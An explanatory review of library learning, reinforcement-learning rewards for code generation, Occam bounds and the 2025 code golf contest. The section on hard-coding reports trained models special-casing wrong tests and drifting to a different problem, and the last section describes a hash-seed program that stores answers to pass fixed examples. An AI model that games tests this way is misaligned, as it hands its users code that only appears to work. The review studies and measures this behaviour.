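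One experiment added Librarian's selection step to ReGAL to test whether better compression helps with new tasks. The modified system generated five candidate libraries and kept the one with the best compression. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, this raised the share of new drawing tasks solved from 49.3% to 69.9%, and of date-handling tasks from 90.2% to 94.7%. This is direct evidence that selecting for compression can produce a more useful library, although the tasks were very simple.

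### Libraries that agents write for other agents

Compression measures how well a library fits existing programs, while LibraryDesignBench measures how well other models can write programs with it. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an AI agent a list of capabilities and two or three example uses, and let it design the rest of the library. Three weaker models then use the library to write programs. In one task, the agent writes a Rust library for reading command-line options, and the models use it to write 13 command-line tools. The benchmark has 15 library tasks in four programming languages, with 242 programs to write.

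Each program's score is the square of the share of tests it passes, multiplied by its simplicity. The benchmark measures simplicity by comparing the program with an expert's solution on four metrics of size and complexity, including lines of code. A program twice as long and complex as the expert's has a simplicity of 0.5, and a shorter one gets no more than 1. Squaring the share of tests passed gives correctness more weight than simplicity. A program that passes 80% of the tests and is as long and complex as the expert's scores 0.64, while one that passes all of them but is 1.5 times as long and complex scores 0.67.

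The table shows some of the results, with scores and simplicity multiplied by 100. People wrote the production library, and programmers already use it.

| Library | Score | Tests passed | Simplicity | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 86.6% | 64.5 | $0.17 |
| By Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.5 | 86.1% | 62.7 | $0.20 |
| Production library | 46.6 | 85.4% | 61.5 | $0.24 |
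| By GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 85.7% | 58.7 | $0.16 |
| None | 34.4 | 86.4% | 46.3 | $0.10 |
| By DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.2 | 84.9% | 42.0 | $0.18 |

The best agents now write libraries about as useful to other agents as human-written ones. In 11 of the 15 tasks, they did so by reproducing the production library's main design. A library made programs simpler but had almost no effect on correctness, and a poor one was worse than none. Programs written with a library also cost more to produce, probably because the models had to read it first. The models without a library didn't get this extra money, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could have used it to simplify their code.

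Even the best libraries left programs much longer than the expert's. Orlanski and colleagues examined 810 programs that were too long and failed some of their tests. In 64% of cases, the extra code was there mainly because the library had the right feature but was too rigid or wordy to use. The library lacked the feature in only 14% of cases. In a separate sample of 180 programs, 41% of the lines that models had written to replace library code duplicated something that was in the library but hidden or broken.

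The researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra more specific instructions for designing a library. It had to write example programs before the library, include examples that run, and test the design with other agents. This raised its score from 44.1 to 46.4 and nearly doubled the cost of designing a library. The researchers tested these changes only together, so it's unclear which helped.

### Counting how often programs call a routine

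A system may solve more tasks after it gains a library without using that library. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined this possibility in *Library Learning Doesn't* for two systems that use language models to solve mathematical problems. LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs that the program Isabelle checks, and it collects lemmas (smaller proven results) for later proofs. TroVE writes Python programs to answer competition questions and collects helper functions.

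LEGO-Prover learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them were among the material it received for its successful attempts. A search of the published records for lemmas that appeared word for word in more than one solution found exactly one, which appeared in two. A second search used lemma names, in case the system had reworded a lemma but kept its name. It found six names that appeared in two solutions and none that appeared in three.

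TroVE's records weren't public, so the figures here come from a new run of the system. After 3,201 questions, its libraries contained 15 functions. Only two of these were reused in correct answers, three times in total. One tests for perfect squares and the other for prime numbers. The count left out import statements, because a language model could easily generate those without a library.

They then made reuse impossible. TroVE normally makes five attempts without the library, five that create a function and five that use an existing one. When they removed the attempts that use an existing function but kept the total at 15, TroVE did better in three of the four subjects they tested and slightly worse in geometry. For LEGO-Prover, they gave each problem its own library. Over two runs on 12 problems, it solved one fewer than the normal version, but this test is too small to settle whether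 reuse helps.

The LEGO-Prover paper had offered another explanation for the system's success, which was that many lemmas "cannot be directly reused but are very helpful as reference examples". *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) tested this by measuring how much of each lemma's text appeared, in the same order, in a finished proof. Retrieved lemmas were more similar to individual proofs than unretrieved ones were, so the system did use some of them as models. But they were no more likely than unretrieved lemmas to resemble two different proofs. The system seems to have written most of its useful lemmas for one problem each.

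### Comparing systems at equal compute

The original evaluations also gave the library systems more computation. In its original evaluation, TroVE answered 20% of the questions, compared with 12% for the same language model without a library. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) gave both systems 15 attempts per question. The plain model then reached 24% and TroVE 22%.

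They also corrected how TroVE chose its final answer. The published method was a majority vote among all 15 attempts, with the shortest program winning a tie, but the code first picked a winner from each group of five. With the correction, TroVE reached 25%, a lead of one percentage point that was not statistically significant.

Counting attempts understates how much computing LEGO-Prover uses, because separate processes improve its lemmas while it attempts the problems. The 2025 study estimated that each attempt used about six times as much computing as one by Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler system without a library, and 14 times as much with the model o3-mini. The table shows the share of problems solved.

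| Language model | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With the two stronger models, LEGO-Prover was ahead when both systems made the same number of attempts, but not at equal cost. These models were more expensive to run, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested them on only 20% and 10% of the problems. The result for GPT-4o mini is the most reliable of the three because it covers the whole test set.

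These studies are strong evidence against the claims made for the two systems, but weaker evidence against libraries in general. The 2024 study suggests that the questions TroVE answered may have too little in common, and that standard Python libraries already contain most of what they share. DreamCoder's tasks, by contrast, were related by design, and its starting language lacked many useful routines.

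Some more recent evidence supports the other side. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (2026) compares methods using different amounts of compute and reports that a system with a growing library outperforms the others at every level.

 

Its system merges related entries as the library grows, and the stored functions gradually become less task-specific. Equal cost is the right basis for the comparison, but better performance alone doesn't show how often later solutions call the stored functions.

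Berlot-Attwell and colleagues recommend that developers who want language models to form reusable libraries use either a dedicated compression tool, as in LILO, or further training, possibly by reinforcement learning with a reward for compression. Kovačič and colleagues suggest that MiniCode could supply such a reward.

### Compressing past programs or future ones

A library that compresses past programs perfectly may still not suit later tasks. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) studied how people deal with this problem. Participants built black-and-white patterns on a 10 × 10 grid by combining simple shapes with operations such as adding, subtracting and reflecting. They could save any intermediate pattern as a helper for later tasks.

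A system that looks only at the past values a helper like this:

value = size of the helper × number of past programs that contain it

The alternative is to count all the programs in the series, including expected future ones. Suppose that a pattern of size 7 contains a part of size 5, and that the next three patterns will contain the same part. After the first task, the whole pattern is worth 7 and the part only 5, so a system that counts only past programs saves the whole pattern. Over all four tasks, the part is worth 20 and the whole pattern is still worth 7.

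The researchers tested two groups of 30 people. In the first experiment, each new pattern extended an earlier one, so compressing the past was a good strategy. In the second, the patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden part, and nobody could build one pattern in a group from another more simply than from that part. The researchers compared people with six models:

- a search without a library
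- a model that saves the helpers that best compress past solutions
- a model that saves each finished pattern
- a model that saves parts of its solutions at random
- GPT-5.2 with access to its earlier helpers
- GPT-5.2 with access to its earlier helpers, tasks and solutions

The search without a library and the models that saved finished patterns or random parts failed to complete at least one of the two series. In the first experiment, people's helpers compressed the full series about as well as those of the model that compresses past solutions, and both came close to the best choice in hindsight. In the second experiment, people's helpers were again close to the best choice and were better than those of the model that compresses past solutions and both versions of GPT-5.2.

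This suggests that people notice how a series of tasks is developing and save what they expect to need. However, the researchers reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations, not by building a model that predicts future tasks. They also used the helpers that participants saved most often, which filters out many individual mistakes. Predicting future tasks is the hard part of building such a library in practice. If the tasks keep changing, how well a routine compresses past programs is at best a rough guide to its value.

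### What to measure

A builder can check a library with three measurements:

- **Direct calls to each routine.** Count only calls in correct solutions to tasks other than the one that produced the routine. Leave out import statements and functions that the language already provides. A routine with no such calls takes up space in the library and makes it harder to search.
- **Success with the library removed, at equal compute.** Give the version without a library the same total budget, including what the other version spends on building, retrieving and reading routines. Keep the rest of the system unchanged, including the number of attempts and the way it picks an answer, unless the budget requires more attempts.
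- **Compression on unseen programs.** Learn the library from one set of programs and measure the compression ratio on another. If tasks arrive in a meaningful order, use the later ones for testing, because a random split would hide a change in the tasks. Programs from a different source are a stricter test. Balogh (2026), in *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?*, learned a library from one collection of everyday events and used it to describe another, at a cost of less than one extra bit per event.

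## Training large language models on code with correctness and length rewards

The language models in LILO and Librarian wrote programs without learning from the results, because their weights stayed fixed. Reinforcement learning can train such a model, and it starts from a far better position than it did with the small networks of 2018. A language model has already learned to predict text that includes much human code, so many of its first attempts run and some pass the tests. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 8B, a fairly small open model, on 250 programming-contest problems. Before further training, the model solved 47% of them when it could revise each program up to eight times.

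The early training also gives the model a prior towards code that resembles published code, which is rarely the shortest. Chen and colleagues print one program that takes about 75 lines to check whether a number is prime, with comments on nearly every step and separate checks for empty and negative input. A length term has to counteract these habits, though some of them help people who read the code.

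### Comparing programs within a group

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes two early systems of this kind, CodeRL (2022) and PPOCoder (2023). CodeRL gave graded penalties to failing programs and trained a critic, a second network that estimates how good a program is. PPOCoder also rewarded programs for resembling a reference solution in their syntax tree and in how data moves between variables, because test results alone were too sparse a reward.

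A critic for a large language model takes a lot of memory. The method most developers now use, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does without one. It samples several programs for the same task, runs the tests, and uses the group's average reward as the baseline:

advantage of a program = (its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four programs for list reversal, and only one passes all the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73, for the passing program and −0.58 for each failing program. The update raises the probability of every token in the passing program and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three.

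A limit keeps the model from changing too much over several updates on the same samples. If a token in a passing program had a probability of 10% and the limit is 0.2, training doesn't reward raising that probability above 12%. If the token was in a failing program instead, training doesn't reward lowering its probability below 8%. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, usually the one it started from.

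If all the programs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. With groups of 16, a model that solves a task in 1% of attempts gets at least one success in 15% of groups, while a model that solves it in 10% of attempts gets at least one in 81%. The method therefore suits tasks that the model already sometimes solves.

Results from COBALT fit this pattern. Chen and colleagues sorted problems by how often the starting model solved them within a few attempts. After training, the success rate rose from 2% to 8% on problems the starting model had rarely solved, from 30% to 57% on those it had solved between a quarter and half of the time, and from 87% to 93% on those it had nearly always solved.

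Dividing by the standard deviation can give a reward difference of one hundredth as much weight as the difference between passing and failing, provided that nothing else in the group differs. If the four rewards are 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, for example, the advantages are again 1.73 and −0.58. This matters for any small term added to the reward, including one for length.

### What to reward besides passing the tests

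In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with five rewards. Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder write code from left to right, while DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which start from masked text and can fill in several positions at once. The rewards were for following the answer format, valid syntax, similarity to a reference solution, passing a static checker (which looks for errors without running the code), and passing tests. All training tasks came from the hard part of one collection, where few programs pass.

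The table gives each model's average over five sets of test problems. The sets overlap, so the averages are only a rough summary.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.1% | 70.7% | 53.9% | 58.8% |
| Format | 70.4% | 70.5% | 52.3% | 56.6% |
| Syntax | 71.4% | 70.5% | 45.0% | 58.6% |
| Similarity | 69.9% | 71.1% | 53.2% | 57.3% |
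| Static checks | 70.0% | 71.2% | 55.5% | 61.4% |
| Tests | 72.6% | 71.1% | 52.2% | 59.4% |

Ouyang and colleagues recommend static checks as a reliable alternative to running tests, and report that the checks can cut training time by up to half. The averages support this recommendation for the two diffusion models. For Seed-Coder, static checks beat tests by a tenth of a percentage point, which could easily be chance, and for Qwen2.5-Coder they made the model slightly worse. A static checker also accepts a program that solves the wrong problem, as long as the code is clean.

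Combining rewards did not reliably help. Qwen2.5-Coder did about as well with all five rewards as with the test reward alone. DiffuCoder's score on HumanEval, a standard set of short problems, fell from 65.2% to 47.6% when the researchers combined the rewards for format and tests. When they instead introduced the rewards one at a time, moving on only once the model did well on the current one, the score recovered to 64.6% in the best case.

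Masud and colleagues are more conservative. They recommend using tests as the main source of reward where tests exist, and rewarding similarity to a reference solution only while successes are rare. Rewards for anything else, such as readable reasoning, should apply only to programs that pass. The advice about similarity makes sense for anyone who wants short programs, since a reference solution is seldom the shortest one and the model would lose reward for writing a shorter one.

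A designer must also decide what to give a program that passes some of the tests. The obvious choice is the share it passes, but in COBALT's preliminary studies this taught the models to keep writing partly correct programs. Chen and colleagues report no figures for this. They switched to four levels:

| Share of tests passed | Reward |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| At least half | 0.2 |
| Fewer than half, but at least one | 0 |
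| None | −0.1 |

Suppose one approach always passes 90% of the tests, while another passes all of them in 40% of attempts and none in the rest. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the first approach gets 0.9 and the second averages 0.4. With the four-level reward, the first gets 0.2 and the second averages 0.34, so the model learns the approach that can solve the task. COBALT also adds a small reward for passing more tests than the best earlier attempt.

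### How often trained models hard-code answers

COBALT trains models to revise their programs. The model sees its earlier attempts and one failed test, then writes a new version. Hidden tests determine the reward for that version. To measure hard-coding, Chen and colleagues swapped the correct outputs of two visible tests, making both wrong. They counted the revisions in which a model changed its program to satisfy a wrong test while still passing all the correct visible ones.

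In one case, the model accepted a test that wrongly labeled 2 as not prime. When a later test wrongly labeled 0 as prime, the model added a line that returns "true" for 0, with a comment attributing the change to the feedback.

GPT-5 sorted the revisions into types, and its labels matched the researchers' on 47 of 50 examples. In the table, "bent logic" means a more general rule that the model distorted to fit the wrong test, and "different problem" means that the program no longer attempts the original task. The totals include a few revisions of other types.

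| Model | Hard-coding | Bent logic | Different problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 73 | 67 | 89 | 229 |
| After reinforcement learning | 435 | 171 | 249 | 855 |
| The same, with wrong tests in training | 15 | 6 | 64 | 85 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 9 | 26 | 25 | 61 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40 | 70 | 82 | 196 |
| The same, with wrong tests in training | 23 | 45 | 45 | 119 |

Training increased hard-coding sixfold in Qwen3 and more than fourfold in the other model, even though the hidden tests never rewarded it. This is probably because the visible tests were always correct during training, so following them always helped. Part of the increase may come from the counting method, since a revision counts only if the program passes the correct visible tests, which a better model manages more often. But Qwen3's success rate on first attempts rose only from 39% to 47%, too little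 to explain a sixfold increase. The figures also count revisions rather than problems, so a model that goes back and forth on one problem adds to the total each time.

The remedy was to include wrong tests in the training data. The researchers ran programs they had already collected against swapped outputs and put the misleading results into the model's input, which required no new attempts by the model. The reward still came from correct hidden tests, so the model could learn to keep a good program when a test was wrong. On the problems with wrong tests, the version of Qwen3 trained without such tests fell from 47.0% to 41.4% over eight revisions, while the version trained with them rose from 47.7% to 50.5%. The version trained with wrong tests lost half a percentage point on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems with correct tests, perhaps because it had become less likely to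 act on valid feedback.

Larger models have the same weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 69% to 51% over eight revisions, and GPT-5 from 82% to 78%. In most of the models, outright hard-coding was less common than drift to a different problem, and such drift is harder to spot in the code. The models couldn't edit the tests in this experiment. Chen and colleagues contrast the experiment with ImpossibleBench (2025), which examines whether models edit the tests or the scripts that run them.

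### Program length and reasoning length

A modern language model often writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it writes the program, so "length" can refer to the reasoning or to the program. COBALT gives a small bonus for longer reasoning and has no term for program length. A penalty on the whole response would mostly shorten the reasoning, which could make the program worse without making it shorter. A penalty meant to produce short programs should therefore measure only the code.

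The update can favour certain lengths even without a length term. The usual form of GRPO averages each response's advantage over its tokens, so an advantage of −1 puts −0.01 on each token of a 100-token response but only −0.0001 on each token of a 10,000-token response. Tokens in long responses therefore get less penalty for failure and less reward for success. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* by dividing by the same fixed number of tokens for every response.

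When rewards are normalized within a group, even a small length bonus can have as much effect as the reward for solving the task. Suppose a program of n characters receives a bonus of 0.01 × (1 − n/100), and a group contains four failing programs, three with 50 characters and one with 10. The long programs receive 0.005 each and the short one 0.009. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.58 and 1.73, the same as if only the short program had solved the task. Lowering the weight of the bonus does not change these advantages, because the division cancels it. On hard tasks, where whole groups fail, the bonus would therefore push the model strongly towards the empty program.

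Giving the bonus only to programs that pass removes this danger. When every program in a group passes, dividing by the standard deviation then turns even a tiny bonus into a full-strength tie-break. As the model improves and more groups pass completely, length has more influence on training. Chambon and colleagues subtract the average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, because their speed measurements are noisy. Without that division, the effect of a length term stays proportional to its weight.

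### A penalty for long drawing programs

Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026), in *IR4RL*, tested several weights for a length term. Their models look at a picture and write a program that draws it, and the main reward is the similarity between the drawing and the picture. To this they added a weight times

1 − (max(0, n − m/2) / m)²

where n is the program's length and m is the length of a reference program, both in tokens. If the reference has 1,000 tokens, a program of up to 500 earns 1. A program of 1,000 tokens earns 0.75, one of 1,500 earns 0, and one of 2,000 earns −1.25. The penalty is mild near the reference length and grows quickly beyond it.

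The researchers tried six weights for the length penalty, from 0.3 to 20. A moderate penalty shortened the programs and improved several measures of picture quality, because the original model often repeated commands that changed nothing. Stronger penalties shortened the programs further but made the drawings much worse.

Improving the main reward helped more than any of the penalties. Kaduri and colleagues ran the unfinished program after each drawing command and rewarded the change in similarity to the target. The reward is positive for a useful command, negative for a harmful one, and zero for a redundant one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also gave a reward after every line, but theirs was always positive, so useless lines raised the total. Rewarding changes avoids this because the changes add up to the final drawing's similarity minus that of a blank page.

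Each token also gets credit for improvements that appear later, reduced by 10% for every token in between. An improvement 20 tokens later counts for about 12% of its value. This favours programs that make progress quickly. The table shows the results for one of the two sets of test pictures.

| Training | Average program length (tokens) | Squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 11,300 | 5.11 |
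| Reward for the final drawing | 5,700 | 5.08 |
| Reward for each change and for the final drawing | 2,500 | 1.17 |

The combined reward did better than every length penalty, even those that produced shorter programs, on all six quality measures. Unlike the length term, it needs no reference program. Scoring the unfinished drawings takes about half the training time, but the combined reward still did better when both versions were trained for the same amount of time.

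For this task, much of the excess length came from a reward that did not distinguish useful commands from useless ones. The result may not carry over to ordinary code, because a drawing with one shape missing is still fairly good, while a program with one line missing usually fails, and most unfinished programs produce no output to score.

### Penalties for programs that are too short

Other designers have had to guard against the opposite problem. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (Shi, Dang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to turn building regulations into code outlines, which list the classes and functions that a compliance checker needs. The main reward is the number of definitions the outline shares with a reference, divided by the number of distinct definitions across both. If the reference contains A, B and C and the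 model writes A, B and D, the reward is 2/4. Invalid Python loses 1 point.

With these two terms alone, an empty answer would earn more (0) than a serious attempt with a syntax error (−1). Shi and colleagues therefore subtract 3 points from any answer that has fewer than 100 tokens and differs from the reference length by more than 25. They chose these values by judgement. Long answers needed no similar penalty, because every invented definition already lowers the main reward. After training, the average number of invented definitions per outline fell from 21.6 to 18.6.

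Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*, train a model to suggest the next line in a programmer's file. The model gets a length reward of 1 for writing exactly one line and 0 for anything else, because extra lines could otherwise earn reward by accident. Both systems reward the right length rather than the shortest possible. This is only possible when the designer knows roughly how long a good answer is.

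### Rewarding speed

Training a model to write fast programs, like training it to write short ones, requires rewarding a second quality without losing correctness. Chambon and colleagues compared several ways to do this on contest problems, ranking each program's running time against human solutions to the same problem. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 7B wrote a correct program, and how often it wrote a correct program that also ranked among the fastest 50% or 30% of human solutions.

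| Reward | Correct | And in the fastest half | And in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Correctness, improved tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Correctness, then running time | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| Correctness plus speed, added together | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
| Correctness, then graded speed rank | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| Success only if correct and fast | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
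| Speed only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adding the two rewards together lowered correctness by 11 percentage points compared with using the improved tests alone, because fast programs received some reward even when they were wrong. Rewarding speed alone left the model unable to solve any problem. The best and simplest reward counted a program as a success only if it was correct and fast enough to rank in the top 30%. Correctness hardly changed, even though correct but slow programs counted as failures. The same reward worked for CWM, a model with 32 billion parameters, whose score for the fastest half rose from 31% to 50% while correctness stayed at 70%.

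Most of the work went into measuring running time. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so small disturbances could decide which program was judged faster. When the researchers retimed unchanged programs on the machines that were also training the model, the programs' rank moved by 41 percentage points on average. So they built larger tests and ran them on separate machines. The trained model, CWM, still rarely matched the best human ideas. It improved how running time grows with input size about half as often as the fastest human programmers did.

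A length term could take the same form, counting a program as a success only if it is correct and shorter than, say, the median human solution. Chambon and colleagues didn't try this. One of their reasons for using a simple pass mark was that graded speed rewards did worse, which they believe happened because timing noise got into the training. That reason wouldn't apply to program length, which can be measured exactly.

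### SOAR: training on failed attempts

GRPO provides no learning signal on a task that the model never solves. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) presents SOAR, a system that makes use of such failures. SOAR writes Python programs for ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the ARC coloured-grid puzzles, and alternates between searching for solutions and training on the results of the search.

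For each puzzle, SOAR's model writes 3,000 programs and then makes 3,000 attempts to repair the more promising ones, using the grids they produced as feedback. A weighted vote among the programs picks the final answers. Most programs fail, but SOAR relabels each failed program as a correct solution to a new puzzle, whose output grids are the ones the program produced, and trains the model on these pairs. DreamCoder's fantasies work similarly, but SOAR's programs come from attempts at real puzzles.

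The number of puzzles a model solves depends on which programs it is trained on. Before any learning, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 29.3% of the training puzzles with 3,000 samples per puzzle. Training only on correct programs raised this to 34.7%, and training on a random selection of relabelled programs raised it to 32.4%. The best result, 36.5%, came from relabelling the 25 most accurate and 25 of the least accurate programs for each puzzle. Like priority queue training, this method imitates selected programs and does not use a policy gradient.

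After four rounds on the training puzzles, SOAR ran two more on the 400 test puzzles, without seeing their answers.

| Model | One attempt | Search without learning | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 7B | 1.0% | 14.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 14B | 1.0% | 19.9% | 42.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 32B | 1.5% | 25.3% | 44.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.5% | 26.3% | 45.5% |

Pooling the programs of five models raised the result to 52%. Search and learning both contributed. The gain from learning doesn't come only from extra computation, since one round of SOAR clearly beat a longer search by the untrained model with the same total computation. However, the final models also trained on programs from all five models and all earlier rounds, so the last column overstates what a single model could achieve by training on its own programs.

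Pourcel and colleagues use program length only as a tie-break in SOAR. Among programs with the same accuracy, SOAR is more likely to train on those with fewer characters, because models that learn from long programs become slow to run. The researchers didn't test whether this preference affects accuracy.

ARC-AGI-1 is no longer a hard benchmark for the best models. In December 2025, its organisers reported a score above 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on a separate set of puzzles. SOAR's scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing the same small models with and without learning.

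### The KoLMogorov Test

In most of these systems, brevity is secondary. Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) made it the goal in *The KoLMogorov Test*, in which a model must write the shortest program that prints a given sequence of data. The sequences come from audio, text, DNA and randomly generated programs.

This test allows hard-coding, but hard-coding gains nothing. A program that stores and prints a 1,000-byte sequence is slightly longer than the sequence, while a 60-byte program that computes it is only 6% of the sequence's size. The score therefore needs no hidden tests and no weight for length, and a designer can generate as many new tasks as training requires. However, the reward can be very sparse, because a program that gets one byte wrong fails, and noisy data such as audio may have no short exact program.

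GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the strongest models when the researchers ran the test, did poorly on both real and generated sequences. Both are now well behind the best models, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models could do. Smaller models that the researchers trained on generated sequences compressed new sequences of that kind better than earlier methods had. Little of the improvement carried over to real data, because the prior supplied by the generated programs did not suit recordings or genomes.

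## Testing whether short programs generalise and can be understood

In the KoLMogorov Test, a program only has to print data that the model can already see, but most programs also have to handle new inputs. The theoretical case for preferring short programs when inputs are new is based on a theorem about how often a program that fits its examples can be wrong.

### The Occam bound

In *Occam's razor* (1987), Blumer and colleagues showed that any efficient method for finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the observations is also an efficient method for learning to predict new ones. In its simplest form, the result applies to a program with a description of L bits that gets n randomly drawn examples right. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new examples it gets wrong is at most

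(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a program of 80 bits and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 55.5 + 4.6, or about 60. After 1,000 examples, the error rate is at most 6%, with 99% confidence. After 15 examples, the number DreamCoder had for each list task, the formula gives a limit of 400%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. With 15 examples, the limit is below 100% only for programs shorter than 15 bits.

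A textbook chapter, also called *Occam's Razor*, gives a short proof. Suppose a program is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. The probability that it gets all n random examples right is less than (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>, which is less than e<sup>−εn</sup>. There are 2<sup>L</sup> descriptions of L bits, so the probability that any such program fits all the examples is at most 2<sup>L</sup> × e<sup>−εn</sup>. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula. In the 80-bit case, there are about 10<sup>24</sup> candidates, and a candidate with an error rate above 6% has a probability below 10<sup>−26</sup> of passing all 1,000 tests.

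The proof covers every candidate program at once, so it holds however the learner found the program. But Keinath-Esmail and Louis point out in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025) that the examples must be free of errors, independent of each other and drawn from a single distribution. The guarantee applies only to new inputs from that distribution, so a program that passed 1,000 tests on lists of up to five numbers has no guarantee for lists of 100 numbers.

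The most important condition is that the designer chooses how to encode programs before seeing the examples. Otherwise, someone could look at 1,000 examples and then design a language in which a single bit stands for a table of them. The formula would give an error bound of about 0.5%, even though the table fails on everything it doesn't contain. A learned library raises a milder form of the same problem. If the library was learned from the same examples, L has to include its definitions.

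The designer can use any language chosen in advance, but the choice changes the guarantee. The list-reversal program takes 28.1 bits in the original language and 18 bits with `first` and `rest`. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5% with 99% confidence takes 482 examples in the first language and 342 in the second, although the program behaves the same in both.

Cosma Shalizi argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) that the proof works because there are few candidate rules, not because the rules are short. Shalizi numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number is m to the power m<sup>m</sup>, for prime m up to the number of examples. Most of these rules are enormously long, but with 1,000 examples there are only 168 of them, so if one fits every example, its error rate is below 1% with 99% confidence.

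This is a sound objection to treating the theorem as proof that simple programs are more likely to be true. It matters less to someone building a system, because a language that gave those 168 rules short names would describe each in about 7.4 bits. The practical difficulty is choosing a language in which a correct program is short. The bound still holds in a badly chosen language, but the learner may find no short program that fits.

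### When a stored table loses to a rule

The bound also shows why a table of stored answers predicts nothing. The textbook chapter considers yes-or-no questions about k-bit inputs, for which a table needs k + 1 bits per example. Even a table that stored only the answers would need one bit per example, so L would be at least as large as n. The formula could not guarantee an error rate below 69%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

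As with list reversal, a length preference rejects the table only when it takes more bits than the rule. The table needs some code for looking up answers, plus a number of bits for each answer:

table length = lookup code + examples × bits per answer

Suppose the rule takes 100 bytes (800 bits) and the lookup code takes 50 bytes (400 bits). The table, including its lookup code, is then longer than the rule only if the answers take more than 400 bits.

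| Answer | Bits per example | Examples needed for the rule to win |
|---|---|---|
| A 10 × 10 grid in ten colours, with no pattern | 332 | 2 |
| One cell in ten colours | 3.3 | 121 |
| Yes or no | 1 | 401 |

Real grids have patterns, so a compressed table would stay competitive with a general program for more tests than the first row suggests. The number of tests alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether the reward will favour hard-coding. Multiplying it by the information in each answer gives a better one.

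### The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship

The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship tested this on a large scale. Contestants competed to write the shortest Python program for each of the 400 training puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. The organisers hoped that these programs could become reference solutions for the puzzles, according to NeurIPS's *The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship*.

Each puzzle normally has only three to five examples. Moffitt (2025), the contest's host, explains in *ARC-GEN* that similar contests had attracted many hard-coded entries, which stored the output grids as large integers, lists of coloured cells or compressed text. Moffitt therefore wrote a generator for every puzzle, checked that each could reproduce all the original examples, and used the generators to make 100,000 examples, about 250 per puzzle. An entry had to get all of them right. Moffitt expected that hard-coded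 programs would still be possible but far too long to compete.

That expectation failed for at least one puzzle. Task 48 shows two red blocks and some cyan cells. The output is one cyan cell if a cyan path connects the blocks, and one black cell otherwise. The contest used 270 fixed examples. In *fun with magic hashes in python*, lydxn, a member of the second-placed team, describes a 92-byte program that stores the answers and is shorter than one that looks for a path.

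The program uses Python's `hash` function, which turns data into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same data. It puts a string of characters, called a seed, in front of the grid and reads the answer from one bit of the result. A random seed gives all 270 answers correctly with probability 2<sup>−270</sup>, so trying whole seeds would take far too long. Instead, lydxn divided the examples into 39 groups. The last group uses only the final character of the seed, the group before it uses the final two, and so on. A computer could then choose the characters one at a time from the end, going back when it got stuck, and it finished in under an hour.

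On a new grid, the result would be right about half the time. The seed takes 39 bytes and the rest of the program 53, and every seven further examples would add roughly one byte. If a program that worked out the answers instead of storing them took 150 bytes, the contest would have needed about 680 examples for that program to be shorter. After the contest, participants shortened the stored version to 89 bytes, partly by exploiting the 186 cyan answers, which reduces the storage needed to about 0.9 bits per answer.

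We can't tell from one puzzle how common such entries were, and for puzzles that return whole grids, Moffitt's reasoning is consistent with the arithmetic. But the contestants could run their programs on the same examples that decided whether an entry was valid. An organiser with a generator could draw new examples after the deadline, and the 92-byte program would fail almost at once.

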